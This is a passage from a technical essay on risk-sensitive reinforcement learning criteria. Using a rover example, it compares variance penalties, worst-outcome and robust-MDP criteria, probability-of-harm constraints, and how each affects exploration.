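One remedy is to count only shortfalls. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) discusses the semi-variance,

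$$E\big[(G - E[G])^2 \,\mathbf{1}\{G \le E[G]\}\big],$$

which leaves out every return above the mean. The free offer has a semi-variance of 99 and a score of 9.01, so the rover now accepts. For the original slope, the change makes almost no difference, since nearly all of its variance comes from the crash.

This remedy does not solve a worse problem. Suppose the rover is sliding toward a cliff. If it does nothing, it will certainly be lost, for a return of −100. Because this outcome is certain, its variance and semi-variance are both zero, and its score is also −100. An emergency manoeuvre would save the rover half of the time, for a return of 30, and cannot make things worse. However, the manoeuvre has a mean of −35 and a variance of 4,225. At a weight of 0.05, it scores about −246 with variance and about −141 with semi-variance, so the rover does nothing under either criterion.

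The example is artificial, but the weight is not extreme. The same weight of 0.05 was too small to keep the rover off the slope in version A, where it had a safe road, yet here it is large enough to keep the rover passive when it is in danger.

Exponential utility avoids this error, because a plan that does at least as well as another in every outcome never gets a lower value. Mean-variance can also have this property if one modifies it. *Time-Inhomogeneous Volatility Aversion for Financial Applications of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a monotone version, which scores a random reward $X$ by

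$$\sup_{Y \ge 0}\big\{E[X - Y] - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(X - Y)\big\}.$$

In effect, the agent can discard any part of a windfall before calculating the variance. The free offer then gets a small positive score, and the manoeuvre always scores at least as high as doing nothing. The objection about good surprises therefore rules out plain variance, but not every criterion derived from it.

### Plans that the agent will not want to follow

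In version B, suppose that the weight is 2 and that the rover may mix the road and the slope after its measurement. Before setting out, it calculates what to do if the ground turns out to be firm. Driving on the slope for all nine remaining days gives the whole plan a score of 13.9. Driving on the slope for six days and on the road for three gives a score of 15.1. The second plan scores higher because it lowers the return on firm ground to 21, closer to the 9 that the rover would earn on loose ground. The rover thus plans to waste three days on the road after a measurement showing that the slope is safe.

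Once the measurement has shown firm ground, nine days on the slope return 27 with no variance, so recalculating would lead the rover to abandon its plan. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, prove the general point with a two-step task. If the agent plays, it first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a reward of 0 and a reward of 1. Under a variance limit of zero, the best policy chooses 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1, so the total is always 1. An agent that always chose 1 would total 1 or 2. The limit therefore lowers the agent's average total by half a point without improving its worst result.

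An agent with unexpectedly high early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. The danger depends on how the agent can lose reward. A rover that can lose reward by driving slowly may harm nobody, but if it can only lose reward by hitting something, the criterion gives it a reason to do so. Replanning at every step removes this behaviour, though the agent then no longer maximizes the original criterion. *Replay For Safety* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) avoids the problem by using the variance of single rewards, so that earlier luck does not affect later choices.

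Time inconsistency also makes the best plan hard to compute. For expected return, an algorithm can work backward from the last step, because the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. This property, called Bellman's principle of optimality, does not hold for mean-variance criteria.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the best policy under a variance limit is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Their proof starts from a list of whole numbers $r_1, \dots, r_n$. With probability one half, the task ends immediately with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent takes $n$ steps and chooses at each step $i$ whether to gain or lose $r_i$. Its return has zero variance only if its gains and losses cancel exactly. Deciding whether this is possible is the same as deciding whether the list can be split into two groups with equal sums,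 which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

This objection is weaker than it may sound, because the difficulty comes partly from very large numbers. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give algorithms that find approximate solutions in reasonable time when the rewards are modest whole numbers and the agent keeps track of its total so far. However, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) reported that no efficient approach existed for the total reward over a fixed number of steps, and then proposed its own method. All of these results assume that the agent already knows the transition probabilities.

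### Estimating variance before anything has gone wrong

A learning agent has to estimate variance from experience, which is harder than estimating an average. Panda and colleagues explain that expected return follows a simple recursion from one state to the next, but variance does so only if the algorithm tracks additional quantities. Most methods train a second estimator for variance, and its errors affect the policy and can make the agent oscillate or become too cautious.

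Panda and colleagues do without the second estimator and measure how much the agent's own value estimates fluctuate. In a case study on manufacturing superconductors, one version of their method cut the variability of the product's critical current by 74% and the standard deviation of the return by 63%. In such a factory, uneven output is itself the harm, so the mean-variance criterion is a sensible choice.

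This method is much less suitable for exploring. Its convergence proof requires only that the variance estimates stay bounded, not that they are accurate. In the simplest version, where the agent keeps a table with one value for each action in each state, the value of an untried action has never changed, so its measured fluctuation and its penalty are both zero. A rover using this method would apply no penalty for the risk of the slope until it had driven there.

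Other estimators might start with a large variance for untried actions, but that number would come from the designer, not the data. A rover that has only driven on the road has no evidence about how much returns vary on the slope.

### Harm that the return leaves out

In all of the rover calculations, a crash lowers the return. Geibel and Wysotzki, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), studied tasks where harm has little or no effect on the return. Their example is a chemical plant whose return is its yield. They consider it inappropriate to include the cost of an explosion in the return when human lives are at stake.

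Geibel and Wysotzki's simplest task is a 6 × 6 grid with eleven error states along two edges. One goal is next to the error states and another is in the far corner. Each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 for everything else, and entering an error state ends the run. A policy that heads straight for the error states earns 0 on almost every run, so its return hardly varies. Geibel and Wysotzki found that its variance was no higher than that of a policy heading straight for the goals. The worst-case criterion does not help either, because the worst case is the same for all policies in this grid.

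The grid shows that low variance can accompany high risk, but not that a mean-variance agent would choose the risky policy. The goals have a much higher average, so the agent would prefer them unless it put a large weight on variance.

Geibel and Wysotzki's second task is stronger evidence. A controller sets the outflow of a tank that feeds a distillation column. Its reward is highest when the outflow is exactly 0.8, but it also has to keep the tank's level between 0.25 and 0.75. A controller that always chooses 0.8 earns the best possible return on every run, with zero variance, but it ignores the level. With average inflows, the level rises from 0.4 to 0.74 in the first four steps. Because the inflow fluctuates, there is about a 30% chance that the level is over the limit at that point. No weight on the variance can make an agent reject this controller, because no other controller has a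 higher expected return or a lower variance. Geibel and Wysotzki tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's risk-sensitive learner on the task, and changing its risk parameter made no difference.

Adding a penalty for overflow to the reward would change this, but the size of the penalty is difficult to choose. The problem in the tank example is that the reward omits the harm. This omission affects expected return and worst-case return as much as variance.

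### Measuring the chance of failure directly

Geibel and Wysotzki's solution is to keep harm out of the return and measure it separately. They define the risk of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ as the probability of ever reaching an error state,

$$\rho^\pi(s) = \Pr\big(\text{the run enters an error state} \mid s_0 = s\big),$$

and look for the policy with the highest value among those whose risk is at most a chosen limit. Since a run ends at its first error, the number of errors is either 0 or 1, and its expected value is exactly the risk. This makes the problem a constrained MDP in which a limit on expected cost is also a limit on the chance of any harm.

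Their algorithm maximizes $\xi V^\pi - \rho^\pi$, where $V^\pi$ is the expected return and $\rho^\pi$ is the risk. It starts with the weight $\xi$ at zero, which gives the lowest-risk policy, and raises $\xi$ in steps until the risk passes the limit. In the grid, with a limit of 0.13, the lowest-risk policy kept the risk within the limit from every starting state that was not an error state, and its average value was 0.442. The highest-value policy reached 0.46, about 4% more, but exceeded the risk limit from two starting states.

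The controller also did well on the tank task. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, its total squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.02 per run, compared with 0.0484 for an earlier analytical method.

This is clearly a better definition of harm than variance. It separates disasters from windfalls, assigns the highest possible risk to a policy that is sure to fail, and lets the designer set a limit that is easy to understand. But the agent still has to enter error states to learn $\rho^\pi$. Starting with the lowest-risk policy does not avoid this, because the agent first has to find out which policy that is.

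Confirming that a policy's risk is low takes many runs. If runs are independent, it takes about 3,000 without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%. If the true risk is 2%, that many runs would produce about 60 failures on average. Geibel and Wysotzki could restart their simulated tasks after every error, which the operators of a single rover cannot do.

García and Fernández responded to this in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2012) by redefining risk again. Their agent remembers the states it has visited and treats any state too far from all of them as risky, whether or not anything bad has happened there. It can learn this kind of risk without crashing, but it needs a safe policy to start from.

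## What a worst-case criterion guarantees, and when

Premise 3 of the argument against the three criteria is that a worst-case criterion rules out harm. Researchers use "worst case" for two criteria, which can lead to opposite actions. The worst-outcome criterion evaluates a policy by the lowest return it can have in a known environment. The worst-model criterion evaluates a policy by its average return in the least favourable environment the agent considers possible.

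### The worst outcome and the worst model

Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that expected value can be a treacherous basis for decisions and proposed minimizing the worst-case total cost instead. In terms of rewards, this worst-outcome criterion is

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi} G(w),$$

where $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of runs that can occur under the policy $\pi$ and $G(w)$ is the return of the run $w$. A run counts as long as it is possible, however improbable it is.

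The example by Heger mentioned earlier has two policies, $\pi$ and $\mu$. García and Fernández give the returns:

| Policy | Expected return | Worst return |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi$ | $311 + 2\gamma$ | $44 + 2\gamma$ |
| $\mu$ | $310 + 2\gamma$ | $310 + 2\gamma$ |

With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the average return is 312.8 for $\pi$ and 311.8 for $\mu$, so a risk-neutral agent picks $\pi$. An agent using the worst-outcome criterion picks $\mu$, because $\mu$ returns 311.8 every time, whereas the worst run of $\pi$ returns 45.8.

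Most people would probably agree with that choice. But the criterion would still pick $\mu$ if $\pi$ averaged ten thousand points, or if the chance of the bad run were one in a billion.

The worst-model criterion comes from work on a different problem. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the observation that the best policy can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which engineers often cannot estimate accurately. Their criterion is

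$$\max_\pi \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_{\pi,p}[G],$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the uncertainty set and $E_{\pi,p}[G]$ is the expected return of $\pi$ if $p$ is the true model. An MDP with a set of transition functions in place of a single one is called a robust MDP. Iyengar developed a similar theory, also published in 2005. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, quote Iyengar's stated aim, which is to make the best policy less sensitive to ambiguous transition probabilities. That aim does not mention harm.

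The rover in version A shows how much the two criteria can differ. The table compares three descriptions of the danger on the slope. The returns are still 10 for the road and either 30 or −100 for the slope.

| What the operators know about the slope | Worst outcome | Expected return in the worst model |
|---|---|---|
| It destroys a rover in 2% of missions, at random | −100 | 27.4 |
| It destroys a rover at random in some share of missions between 1% and 5% | −100 | 23.5 |
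| It is either firm or loose, and they do not know which | −100 | −100 |

The worst-outcome criterion keeps the rover on the road in all three cases, but the worst-model criterion does so only in the last. When the chance of losing the rover on the slope is known to be exactly 2%, the uncertainty set contains a single model, so the worst-model criterion reduces to expected return. When the chance is known only to be between 1% and 5%, the rover still takes the slope under this criterion, even though the calculation uses the 5% figure.

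The operators' original estimate, a 2% chance that the ground is loose, fits two of these descriptions. The slope's value is 27.4 if they average the firm and loose models into one, so the rover drives onto it, but −100 if they keep the models separate, so the rover stays on the road.

Averaging models can hide a danger in a second way. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely models in which a policy is unsafe but looks safe in the averaged model. For instance, a rover might have to return through a gate that either always opens or never opens. In the averaged model, the gate opens on half the attempts, so a rover that keeps trying will eventually get through. In reality, there is a 50% chance that it will be stuck at the gate forever.

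### Learning the worst outcome by experience

The worst-outcome criterion needs surprisingly little information. Littman and Szepesvári (1996), in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, write the value of a state $s$ under this criterion as

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{s' :\, P(s,a,s') > 0} V(s') \Big].$$

For each action $a$, the agent adds the immediate reward $R(s,a)$ to the discounted value of the worst state $s'$ that could come next. The only thing that matters about a transition probability is whether it is zero. An agent that knows which transitions are possible can therefore find the right policy even if it misjudges how likely each one is.

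Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning (pronounced "Q-hat"), learns these values without a model. It adapts Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, the agent computes a target, which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Ordinary Q-learning moves the old estimate part of the way toward the target. Q̂-learning takes whichever of the two is lower:

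$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Big( \hat Q(s,a),\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') \Big).$$

Suppose operators run a series of one-day missions, replacing any rover that is lost. The road gives a return of 1. The slope gives 3, but each crossing has an independent 2% chance of a slide, which gives a return of −100. The agent always picks the action with the higher estimate, and both estimates start at 5.

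1. The agent tries the road first. The target is 1, which is below 5, so the road's estimate falls to 1.
2. The slope's estimate is still 5, so the agent tries the slope next. If there is no slide, the target is 3 and the estimate falls to 3.
3. Since 3 is higher than 1, the agent keeps choosing the slope. Each safe crossing gives a target of 3 and changes nothing.
4. Eventually a slide destroys a rover. The target is −100, and the estimate falls to −100.
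5. The agent returns to the road for good. Even if it crossed the slope safely a million more times, the estimate would stay at −100, because the rule can never raise it.

An ordinary Q-learner that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each target would react less strongly to the slide, lowering its estimate from 3 to −7.3. Sixteen safe crossings would then bring the estimate back above the road's value of 1.

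It is reasonable for an agent using this criterion never to forget a bad event, since a single slide proves that slides are possible, however many safe crossings follow. The rule is less suitable when the evidence is unreliable or out of date. If a faulty sensor reports a crash once, the agent will avoid a harmless action forever. It will also keep avoiding a slope where a real slide occurred, even after engineers reinforce it.

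Littman and Szepesvári state that every estimate must start above the true worst-case value. If both estimates had started at 0, neither could have risen, and the agent would never have learned that the road earns 1. But high starting estimates also make the agent try the slope, so the algorithm begins by exploring optimistically, much like R-MAX, even though its criterion is the most cautious one.

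García and Fernández describe $\hat Q$ as essentially a lower bound on value. This is accurate only once learning has finished. Let $Q^*$ be the true worst-case value, and suppose that every estimate is at least as high as the corresponding $Q^*$. Then

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a') \;\ge\; r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \;\ge\; Q^*(s,a),$$

because $Q^*(s,a)$ is the lowest value that the middle expression can take. Both numbers in the update rule are thus at least $Q^*(s,a)$, and so is the new estimate. The estimate approaches the worst case from above and is too optimistic until it gets there.

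In the example, the agent rates the slope at 3 until the first slide, which happens after 50 crossings on average. If the chance of a slide were 0.1%, the first slide would happen after 1,000 crossings on average. The agent also has to learn about each slope separately, so it could lose a rover on each of ten similar slopes.

Building a model first does not solve this problem. Littman and Szepesvári show that an agent can learn worst-case values from an estimated model if the set of transitions it considers possible eventually becomes correct. Their simple method is to treat every unobserved transition as impossible. With enough experience, the agent will observe every possible transition, but until then it treats any disaster it has not seen as impossible.

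An agent that learns about the worst outcomes only from experience has to encounter them first. To prevent this, someone has to tell the agent in advance what could go wrong.

### Planning against the worst model

A robust MDP contains this information in its uncertainty set. In a shorter paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui show how to compute the best policy for a given set. They describe the problem as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called nature, which chooses the transition probabilities to make the agent's result as bad as possible. In terms of rewards, their method, robust dynamic programming, uses the recursion

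$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ r_t(s,a) + \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big].$$

The algorithm starts at the final step and works backward. For every state and action, it finds the probabilities in the set $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ that give the lowest average value at the next step. It adds the immediate reward and picks the action with the highest total in each state. With the uncertainty sets that Nilim and El Ghaoui recommend, this takes only slightly more computation than ordinary dynamic programming.

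The recursion takes little compute because nature chooses separately for each state and action, an assumption called rectangularity. This assumption can also make the calculated worst case worse than anything that could really happen. Suppose a rover has to cross two valleys. It gets stuck in the first if the weather is wet and in the second if it is dry, and getting stuck loses 5 points. The weather is the same in both valleys, so the rover always loses 5. But if nature chooses separately for each valley, it can make the first wet and the second dry, which gives a worst-case loss of 10. The rover would then choose a detour that always loses 7 over a crossing that really loses 5.

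Nature may also change its choice from one step to the next. Nilim and El Ghaoui would prefer a version in which nature chooses only once, because fixed probabilities are easier to estimate. That version seems hard to solve, so they approximate it with the one in which nature's choice can change. The approximation is never too optimistic, because it only gives nature more options. With discounting, the gap between the two versions shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

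Moldovan and Abbeel see a more serious problem with treating each state separately. They consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about actions before trying them, which requires uncertainty that is correlated across states. If two neighbouring slopes have the same soil, evidence about one is evidence about the other. An uncertainty set that lets the dynamics of each slope vary independently discards this evidence.

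### Choosing the uncertainty set

In Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood models, the designer counts how often each transition has occurred and builds the set from every model that makes those counts reasonably likely. Suppose the operators have records of other vehicles crossing the slope 100 times without a slide. If the chance of a slide is $q$, the probability of this record is $(1-q)^{100}$. Discarding every $q$ that makes this probability less than 5% leaves a range from 0 to about 2.95%.

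In the worst of these models, a one-day mission on the slope has an expected return of about −0.04, so a robust agent takes the road. After 153 safe crossings, the upper end of the range would be about 1.94%, and the agent would switch to the slope.

Another type of uncertainty set contains every model within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of a reference model. Nilim and El Ghaoui require a reference that gives every transition a positive probability. Observed frequencies do not meet this condition when a possible event has not yet occurred. After 100 safe crossings, the observed frequency of slides is zero. If the observed frequencies are used as the reference, every model with slides is infinitely far from it. An operator who overlooked the condition would therefore get an uncertainty set containing only models in which the slope is perfectly safe.

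Designers can also list the models one by one. *Q-Learning under Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) argues that sets containing every model near a reference model are too conservative, because they include many intermediate models that nobody intended. It lets the designer specify a few competing scenarios instead, such as firm and loose ground. The resulting set is easy to understand, but it omits any scenario the designer didn't think of.

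Data alone cannot determine which environments the worst case should cover. In *Towards Min Max Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues look for the actions with the best worst-case return over all environments compatible with the observed data and some prior knowledge. They assume that the environment is Lipschitz continuous, which limits how fast the effects of an action can change between nearby states. Without such an assumption, observations in one state would put no limit on what could happen in a nearby state.

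### The guarantee

If the true model $p^*$ belongs to the uncertainty set, then for every policy $\pi$,

$$E_{\pi,p^*}[G] \;\ge\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_{\pi,p}[G].$$

The inequality holds because the minimum over a set is no greater than the value for any member of the set. The right-hand side is therefore a lower bound on the policy's true expected return, and the worst-model criterion selects the policy with the highest such bound.

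This guarantee corrects a weakness of fixed penalties, which limit the chance of harm only according to the agent's own model. Suppose the true chance of losing a rover on the slope is $q$. The expected return is then $30 - 130q$, and if its floor is $L$,

$$q \le \frac{30 - L}{130}.$$

A floor of 23.5 limits the true chance of a loss to 5%, even though the operators do not know that chance. A floor of 10 allows a chance of up to 15.4%, so a floor that looks acceptable as a return can permit a lot of harm.

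The worst-outcome criterion offers a stronger guarantee when the agent knows every possible outcome, because no run can then return less than the floor. In version A of the rover example, the road has a floor of 10 and a wrecked rover always returns −100, so a rover that meets this floor is certain to survive.

Both guarantees fail if the agent's uncertainty set omits the true parameters. If the operators assume a chance between 1% and 5% but the slope actually destroys 30% of rovers, the expected return is −9, well below the supposed floor of 23.5. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* builds its uncertainty set from past observations and makes it large enough to contain the true parameters with a probability of $1-\beta$, which the designer chooses. The floor then holds with at least that probability. If $\beta$ is 5%, up to one data set in twenty would produce a set that omits the true parameters,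 and the agent could not tell which.

### When the floor does not protect anyone

The guarantee covers only return, not harm that the reward leaves out, such as the overflow in the tank task. If the rover could earn 30 with certainty by driving over another team's fragile instruments, that route would have the highest floor under both criteria. Enlarging the uncertainty set to cover more kinds of ground would not change that.

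A lower bound on the total return also does not rule out runs in which harm occurs but later rewards make up for it. García and Fernández warn, in discussing risk-sensitive methods, that something with high long-term utility may have fatal consequences in the short term.

The worst-outcome criterion also cannot rank policies that all have the same worst outcome. This happens in Geibel and Wysotzki's grid. It would happen to the rover too if the road had a one-in-a-million chance of a breakdown that destroys the rover, for a return of −100. The slope has the same worst outcome, so the criterion would give no reason to prefer the road. If the designer broke the tie by expected return, the rover would take the slope.

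Here a very rare event stops the criterion from restricting anything, whereas the usual complaint is that such events make it too restrictive. A designer could exclude events below some probability, but the agent would then need accurate probabilities again.

The worst-model criterion avoids this tie by averaging over outcomes. A one-in-a-million breakdown lowers the road's expected return by about 0.0001, so the road still scores almost 10 and ranks above any slope with a lower worst-model expected return. But averaging also lets the rover accept a 5% chance of destruction in exchange for more reward.

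### A limit on harm under every model

A designer who wants to rule out harm can limit it directly. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez treat robust MDPs and constrained MDPs as separate extensions of the ordinary MDP. Combining a constraint with an uncertainty set gives the condition

$$\max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \; \Pr_{\pi,p}(\text{harm}) \le \delta.$$

If the true model is in the set, any policy that meets this condition has a true chance of harm of at most $\delta$, whatever reward it earns. Suppose the slope destroys between 1% and 5% of rovers and the operators set $\delta$ at 3%. Under the worst-model criterion alone, the rover would take the slope, but the constraint excludes it, so the rover stays on the road. Unlike the worst-outcome criterion, the constraint also distinguishes a one-in-a-million breakdown from a 5% chance of a slide.

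Robust dynamic programming can check this condition for a given policy. If entering a harmful state has a cost of 1 and ends the run, and nothing else has a cost, the expected total cost is the probability of harm, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's method. The recursion then calculates the highest probability of harm over the set, or an overestimate if it gives nature more freedom than nature really has. Either way, a policy that passes the check meets the condition.

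Finding a policy that meets the condition and also explores well is harder. Moldovan and Abbeel write that it seems impossible to use Nilim and El Ghaoui's method to constrain safety while optimizing a separate exploration objective. The recursion optimizes only one quantity. If that quantity is the chance of harm, the agent has no reason to explore, and if it is reward, nothing limits the harm.

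Premise 3 is therefore true only if the designer defines harm separately from reward and the agent has an uncertainty set that contains the truth before its first action. A worst-case criterion does not supply either condition.

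## Whether worst-case criteria forbid learning

Premise 4 of the argument against the three criteria leads to the charge that an agent that goes by the worst case can't learn about actions it has never tried. Such an action has a bad worst case because nothing in the agent's experience rules out disaster. The agent therefore avoids the action and gets no data about it, so the worst case never improves.

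The rover in version A behaves this way if its uncertainty set contains firm and loose ground as separate models. The slope's worst-case total is −100 and the road's total is 10, so the rover stays on the road, where it learns nothing about the slope. It would do the same on a mission of a thousand days, even though a firm slope would then earn 3,000 and the road only 1,000. It avoids the slope no matter how unlikely the operators think loose ground is.

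A pessimistic agent that underrates an action avoids it, so it doesn't get the experience that would correct its estimate. An optimistic agent such as R-MAX discovers its errors by acting on them, provided it survives.

The first step of the charge needs a qualification, because experience does not exclude disaster on the road either. A road that has held for a hundred days could still collapse on the next. If the rover counted every disaster that its experience fails to exclude, the road and the slope would tie at −100. It refuses the slope only because its operators have chosen, sensibly, an uncertainty set in which the road is safe and the slope may not be.

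### What information is worth in the worst case

The charge is more serious in version B, because the worst-case rover rejects even the safe measurement. Measuring first has a worst-case total of 9, and the road has a total of 10. Neither plan can cause harm, but the rover gives up 17 points if the ground is firm to avoid losing one point if it is loose.

A short calculation shows where the value of the measurement went. Let $G(a,p)$ be the total for plan $a$ if model $p$ is true. For an agent that maximizes expected return, the value of learning the true model immediately and for free is

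$$E_p\big[\max_a G(a,p)\big] - \max_a E_p\big[G(a,p)\big].$$

For the rover, this is 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 10 − 27.4 = 2.2 points. The corresponding value for a worst-case agent is

$$\min_p \max_a G(a,p) - \max_a \min_p G(a,p).$$

An informed rover earns 30 on firm ground and 10 on loose ground, so its worst total is 10. An uninformed rover that stays on the road also has a worst total of 10. In the worst model, the informed rover does what it would have done without the information. Perfect information therefore has zero value under the worst-case criterion, and the rover will not give up any reward to get it.

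A measurement can have positive value under a worst-case criterion. Suppose that the road is closed, a parked rover earns nothing, and exactly one of two slopes is firm. Driving onto either slope without measuring has a worst total of −100, so an uninformed worst-case rover stays parked. If it measures one slope on the first day, the result shows which slope is firm, and the rover earns 27 over the remaining nine days in either case. The measurement raises the worst total from 0 to 27, so the worst-case rover makes it.

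A worst-case agent will therefore give something up for information if that information lets it do better in the worst model. The rover in version B does not, because nothing it could learn would improve its result on loose ground.

### Gaskett's cliff world

The experiment researchers usually cite against worst-case learning is Gaskett's from 2003. García and Fernández report that Gaskett tested Heger's Q̂-learning in a cliff world, a grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The grid was stochastic, so moves could go wrong, and the agent always picked the action with the highest estimate. It never reached the goal. Gaskett found that the algorithm's extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

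A likely explanation is that the usual cliff world has its goal at the edge of the cliff. If any move can go wrong, every route to the goal risks a fall. Q̂-learning keeps the lowest target so far, so after enough falls it assigns every approach to the goal the value of a fall.

Gaskett also proposed a softer rule, β-pessimistic Q-learning. It changes the target of ordinary Q-learning by mixing the best next action with the worst one:

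$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[r + \gamma\big((1-\beta)\max_{a'}Q(s',a') + \beta\min_{a'}Q(s',a')\big) - Q(s,a)\Big].$$

$\alpha$ is the step size, and $\beta$, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the degree of pessimism. (García and Fernández omit the final $-Q(s,a)$ from the rule, but the estimates would not settle without it.) With $\beta$ at 0.5, Gaskett's agent was about as pessimistic as Q̂-learning, although it did reach the goal in some cases.

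The pessimism at β = 0.5 is less surprising given that Gaskett's rule assumes the agent will, with probability β, choose the worst action available to it. Q̂-learning instead assumes that the agent will choose well but have bad luck. Suppose a rover is at the edge of a cliff, where one action leads to a goal worth 10 and another drives it over for −100. With no discounting, the value of this position under Gaskett's rule is $10 - 110\beta$. This is already negative when β is 0.1 and falls to −45 when β is 0.5, so a rover that can earn 0 by staying away would never approach the goal.

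Gaskett's result supports Mihatsch and Neuneier's complaint that the worst-case criterion is too restrictive, but it does not show that worst-case agents refuse to explore. A Q̂-learning agent begins with high estimates and tries everything that looks good, so the agent in the cliff world presumably stopped approaching the goal because it had fallen. The danger was real and came from inherent uncertainty, which more data could not have removed.

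The verdict that Q̂-learning is too pessimistic also rests on less evidence than one would expect from the number of citations. Szlak and Shamir repeat it, and *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) takes it from García and Fernández, but both cite the same experiment. *Risk Aware RL* (Tosatto, 2018) makes the same criticism without adding a new test.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019) later used a rule like Gaskett's in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, treating the mixing weight as the probability that an attacker or a fault takes control of the next action. Their agent can prepare for attacks that never occur in training because it uses its own estimates to calculate what an attacker would do. They report better performance than standard methods both early in learning and at the end.

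The agent explores because it evaluates one policy and follows another during training. Its estimates are pessimistic, but it still takes random actions with probability ε. This answers the objection that pessimism prevents learning, but it leaves the agent unprotected during training.

### Rules that ignore their data

A worst-case criterion can also lead an agent to ignore data it already has. Suppose the operators receive free records of 1,000 earlier crossings of a slope. They are planning a one-day mission in which taking the road earns 1 and crossing the slope earns 3, or −100 if there is a slide. They consider every slide probability $q$ from 0 to 1 possible, and they must decide before reading the records how they will act on each possible set of results.

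One cautious rule is to take the slope only if the records show no slides at all. If the true chance of a slide is $q$, this rule has an expected return of

$$1 + (1-q)^{1000}\,(2 - 103q).$$

Staying on the road earns exactly 1 in every model. The rule earns 3 when $q$ is zero, but when $q$ is above about 1.94%, the second bracket is negative and the rule's expected return is slightly less than 1. The shortfall is greatest when $q$ is about 2.04%, at roughly one ten-billionth of a point. The worst-case criterion therefore prefers staying on the road, and the operators have no use for the records.

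A cleverer rule would not help. Any rule that sometimes takes the slope has some chance of taking it when $q$ is too high, because a misleading record is always possible. Statisticians call a rule that ignores the sample in this way a no-data rule. Million-to-one bad luck makes the worst-outcome criterion avoid a risky action, and here the same kind of bad luck makes the worst-model criterion avoid learning from evidence.

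An agent using a worst-case criterion can still learn if it discards models after seeing the data. García and Fernández classify Nilim and El Ghaoui's robust MDPs as a worst-case method, yet a robust agent that uses Nilim and El Ghaoui's likelihood sets does learn. In the earlier example, it switched to the slope once it had records of 153 safe crossings. Such an agent accepts a small chance that it has discarded the true model, which a rule chosen in advance to do well in every model cannot allow.

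Other people's data may easily persuade such an agent to enter the slope. Suppose that the slope destroys an unknown share of ten-day missions, from none to all. If the operators discard models that give the record a probability below 5%, then 18 earlier missions without a loss are enough. The highest share of losses in the remaining models is about 15.3%, and the slope's expected return in that model is just above 10. The worst-case criterion has a reputation for excessive caution, but here it would send a rover onto a slope that might, given the data, destroy about one rover in seven.

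### How the uncertainty set decides

The refusal in version B also depends on the uncertainty set containing only two models, firm and loose, the second of which makes loose ground certain. Operators often know more than that. If they know that the chance of loose ground is at most $\bar q$, then under the worst-model criterion the slope is worth $30 - 130\bar q$, measuring first is worth $27 - 18\bar q$, and the road is worth 10.

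| Highest chance of loose ground | Slope from the first day | Measure first | Road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 27.4 | 26.64 | 10 | Slope |
| 5% | 23.5 | 26.1 | 10 | Measure |
| 50% | −35 | 18 | 10 | Measure |
| 100% | −100 | 9 | 10 | Road |

The worst-case rover measures first whenever $\bar q$ is between about 2.7% and 94.4%. It refuses to measure only if the operators cannot assign firm ground at least a 1 in 18 chance.

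If the operators put the chance of loose ground between 1% and 5%, the worst-case rover has more reason to learn than a rover that maximizes expected return. The expected-return rover uses a single estimate of 2%, so it skips the measurement and drives onto the slope. The worst-case rover plans for 5%, and at that level of danger the measurement is worth spending a day on.

Economists have studied a similar choice in bandit problems. In *Robust Experimentation in the Continuous Time Bandit Problem*, Pourbabaee (2021) considers an agent choosing between an option whose returns it understands and one whose returns are ambiguous. As in the robust form of exponential utility, an imaginary opponent can worsen the agent's model at a penalty. The agent's best strategy is to try the ambiguous option whenever its belief in that option is above a threshold.

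The threshold rises as the agent becomes more averse to ambiguity. A more cautious agent therefore experiments less, but it will still experiment at some level of belief. Pourbabaee also gave the agent a separate, unambiguous source of information about the uncertain option, which raised the threshold further. This second increase need not mean that caution discourages learning, because an agent that can get information elsewhere has less reason to try the option, just as a rover that can measure a slope has less reason to drive on it.

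*Gittins' theorem under uncertainty* (2019) extends the Gittins index to agents that are averse to uncertainty. Gittins and Jones had shown that an agent facing several independent options can calculate a single number for each, the Gittins index, and should always play the option with the best index. The index takes into account what the agent may learn from further plays. The original theorem assumes an agent with no aversion to risk or uncertainty. For an agent averse to uncertainty, caution changes how much a trial is worth, but the index still includes the value of trials.

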